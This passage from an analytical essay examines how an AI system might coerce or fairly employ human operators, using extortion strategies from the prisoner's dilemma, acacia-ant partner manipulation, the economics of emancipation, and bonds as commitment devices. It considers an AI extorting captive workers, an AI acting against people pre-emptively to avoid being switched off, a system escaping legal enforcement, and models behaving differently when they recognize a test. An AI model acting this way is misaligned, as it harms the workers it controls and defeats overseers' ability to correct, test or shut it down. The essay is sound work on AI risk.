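He can raise his own score only by raising hers three times as much. His best reply is to cooperate in every round, which gives him an average of 1.91 and her 3.73. She cheats him in about four rounds out of eleven, but if he refused to cooperate, he would end up with only 1. A longer memory would not help him, since Press and Dyson prove that her score would be the same if he remembered no more than she does.

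If she demanded nearly the whole gain, his score would fall toward 1 however much he cooperated, and he would have little reason to go on. He might also refuse on purpose to make her change her strategy. Press and Dyson point out that this turns the game into an ultimatum, in which she proposes an unequal split and he either accepts it or makes them both suffer. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing only hurts him. An AI employer might do much the same by having operators deal with software that had no power to change their terms.

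An employer using such a strategy would pay its technicians most months, skip a month now and then, and stop paying whenever they stopped working. They could quit without punishment, but keeping the job would still leave them better off than having none. This would not be coercion as long as the employer had not taken away their alternatives, but it would hardly be partnership if the technicians could not see how the gains were split.

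Extortionate strategies do badly in evolving populations. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that they evolve into less coercive ones, and *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that generous strategies do better over time. Extortioners who meet each other keep defecting and earn almost nothing. That might restrain AI agents that mostly dealt with one another, but a single AI system dealing with people would never meet another system like itself.

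People also resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what they were playing against. Some faced an extortionate program and others a generous one that was not designed to come out ahead. In theory, every student would do best by cooperating, but the students cooperated in only 34% of rounds against extortion, compared with 68% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of those who faced extortion did not cooperate at all. The extortionate programs beat every opponent, but the generous programs earned about 18% more than the extortionate ones.

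The students gave up money to punish the program. When a student cooperated 10% less with the harsher extortioner, the program lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents. Technicians who felt cheated might also accept a loss to punish an AI that employed them, which would give the AI a reason to be fair even where it could get away with less.

Other experiments suggest that this protection is weaker in the conditions operators would face. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortion earned more than generosity in a longer game where people knew they were playing a computer. An operator might likewise see less point in punishing a machine to change its behavior.

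Unequal power also weakens resistance. In an experiment reported in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player dealt with two others and could replace one of them every ten rounds with someone waiting outside. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents per interaction, and their partners averaged 16.1. The players who had the power but did not become extortioners averaged 22.1. The few partners who resisted usually lost their places, and many regretted it.

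The researchers did not assign anyone to be an extortioner, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Slightly more than half of the powerful players did not exploit their position this way. But an AI employer with many applicants would have the same power over anyone it could easily replace.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people's attempts at extortion succeeded only when extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player could gain by changing course alone. Otherwise, cooperation collapsed. Extortion can also benefit players who care more about beating others than about their earnings from the game. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners earned less from the game than generous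 players and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus. A developer racing a rival for control of the industry might accept similar losses.

### How acacia trees keep their ants

Some acacia trees in Central America depend on *Pseudomyrmex* ants to defend them. The ants live in the trees' hollow thorns, drink their nectar, and attack insects and larger animals that try to eat the leaves. The exchange looks fair. The trees' nectar contains no sucrose, or ordinary sugar, and the adult ants cannot digest sucrose, so they cannot live on other nectar. Biologists long thought that the ants had simply specialized in the acacias' nectar.

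Martin Heil and colleagues found a different explanation in *Partner manipulation stabilises a horizontally transmitted mutualism* (2014). The tree's nectar contains chitinase, an enzyme that disables the one ants need to digest sucrose. According to National Geographic (2013), ant larvae have a working sucrose-digesting enzyme, but adults permanently lose it after their first sip of nectar. In Atmos' *Symbiotic Ant-Plants and the Changing Math of Mutualism*, Heil compares the tree to an oat milk company selling a drink that stops people from digesting dairy milk.

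The tree needs its ants and feeds them, but it also takes away their outside option. Grasso, Pandolfi and colleagues (2015), in *Extrafloral-nectar-based partner manipulation in plant–ant relationships*, judge that this seems bad for the ants, at least for their chances of returning to a free life. They also report that trees offering more food attract better partners. Ants that defend the tree lived in more than 90% of the acacias that offered the most food, while ants that gave no protection occupied half of the less generous ones. A tree can therefore feed its ants well and still keep them from leaving.

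The comparison has limits. Natural selection produced the nectar, so the case is no evidence about what an AI system would choose. A worker ant also has less to lose than a person does, because it could not leave to raise offspring of its own. The closest human counterpart is scrip, the private money that some American mining companies used to pay workers, which only the company store accepted at full value. An AI employer could pay in credits for its own services. But unlike the ant, which becomes dependent on the nectar with its first meal, a technician can read the terms before her first payday, and she may have a union or a government to object on her behalf.

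### Who gained when forced labor ended

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that states granted freedom because it made them rich. If freedom did raise output, and that was why rulers granted it, a capable AI system might free its workers for the same reason.

Evidence from Russia supports the first part. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, compared provinces before and after 1861, when the government freed the serfs. The share of serfs in the rural population ranged from almost none in Arkhangelsk to 83% in Mogilev, so abolition changed some provinces far more than others. Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate that abolition raised the grain harvested per seed sown by 16.5% and industrial output by 48% in an average province. Army recruits from private estates who were born after emancipation were 1.35 centimeters taller, a sign of better food in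 childhood. The 2018 version of the paper adds that the provinces with the most serfs caught up only partly.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya attribute much of the quick gain in farming after emancipation to the end of the ratchet effect. A serf who harvested twelve sacks instead of ten might find that his landlord wanted two more the next year, so he had little reason to grow the extra grain. Emancipation fixed what former serfs owed. Productivity rose only in provinces where landlords had been unable to commit to fixed dues, which fits this explanation, though they call their evidence indirect.

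That finding also suggests that an AI system could keep its word to human operators without making them partners. A landlord who could bind himself to fixed dues got better work out of his serfs without freeing them, and an AI system that kept exact promises about quotas and rewards might do the same with captive operators.

In the United States, by contrast, southern farm output fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880, when slavery ended, according to several estimates cited by Chicago Booth, a business school. The Civil War contributed to the fall, but so did freed people's choice to work fewer hours. Hornbeck and Logan (2023) argue in *One Giant Leap* that output is the wrong measure. They subtract the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people and find that emancipation reduced those costs by much more than it reduced output. The net gain was equivalent to a 4 to 35% rise in the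 productivity of the whole American economy. The range is wide because nobody knows how to price the costs to enslaved people.

Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) used a model of the American economy in 1860 to estimate the effects of ending slavery. In their model, total output rises by 9.1%, because people leave farming and move north, and manufacturing and services grow by more than agriculture shrinks. The welfare of the enslaved rises by about 1,200%, and slaveholders' profit disappears.

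A slaveholder therefore had no self-interested reason to welcome emancipation, however large the net gain. DeLong (2023) explains in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?* that this gain was what freed people gained minus the income slaveholders lost. Domar's inequality describes the same choice for a single worker.

The second part of Duvenaud's claim is more plausible for states than for owners. A landlord mainly cares about his own estate, whereas a state can tax the new factories and recruit the taller soldiers. Alexander I considered freeing Russia's serfs in 1820, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate, on strong assumptions, that freeing them then would have made Russia about 50% richer by 1913. Productivity may have been a reason to free the serfs, but it took losing the Crimean War to richer countries to make the government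 act. In the United States, emancipation came through a war that slaveholders started and lost.

An AI system that controlled a whole economy would resemble the state more than the landlord, because it would benefit from higher output everywhere. It could have a reason to free its workers where freedom raised output, as it did in Russia. But most of the gain that Hornbeck and Logan measure was relief from suffering, and an AI that did not value human welfare would not count that.

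### Promises that could hold

Someone could pay a coercer to stop. Britain did this in 1833, when Parliament set aside £20 million for slaveholders in its colonies. The people it freed received nothing and had to keep working for their former owners for several years. Russian peasants paid for their own emancipation through government charges for the land transferred from landlords to their communes. Captive operators could likewise promise an AI system part of what they would produce once free, but something would have to make both sides keep the agreement.

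One remedy is to make each promise small. An AI that pays its technicians every week gains much less from cheating them once than one that owes them a year's pay. Lowering d from 16 to 11 in the first example lowers the δs that partnership requires from 0.6 to 0.2. Operators can do the same by delivering spare parts or repairs in stages.

Small promises are not enough when coerced labor is worth more than partnership year after year. The AI then has to put up a bond, meaning something valuable that it loses if it breaks its word. For the AI to keep faith, the bond has to be worth at least

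d − b + δs(k − b)/(1 − δs)

The first part, d − b, is the immediate gain from betrayal, and the rest is the gain from coercion in later years. If b is 10, d is 16 and k is 12, the bond must be at least 9 when δs is 0.6 and at least 24 when it is 0.9. The AI therefore needs a larger bond if it expects to need people for longer.

Someone must also hold the bond where the AI cannot seize it. Today a court or a bank could hold it, and the bond could be money, computing power or access to electricity. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let AI systems own property and make enforceable contracts, so that they have something to lose and a reason to keep trading with people. The proposal suits the period when courts can still enforce their judgments against an AI system. After that it helps operators less, and it could help a hostile system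 gain the means to escape enforcement.

An AI system might also let people test whether it keeps its word, by running copies of it in thousands of invented situations. A human employer cannot prove that he intends to keep a promise. The tests are not yet reliable, because some models behave differently when they recognize a test, but reliable tests would be an advantage over human bargaining.

Operators would also have to make believable promises. An AI that expected people to switch it off once they found a safer replacement would have a reason to act against them first, even if it preferred partnership. A few hundred technicians could offer little assurance that this would not happen, because the decision would be made by companies and governments that were not part of the agreement.

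The hardest promise to secure from an AI is about how it will treat people after it stops needing them. Once it no longer needs their work, it must have some other reason to keep the promise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2009 that this reason could come from the AIs' dealings with one another. If they relied on the same laws of property and contract that protect people, they might hesitate to rob people for fear of weakening those laws. This could work if the AIs could not easily exclude people from the laws' protection. American slaveholders maintained such an exclusion for generations, enforcing contracts among themselves while the law treated the people they held as property.
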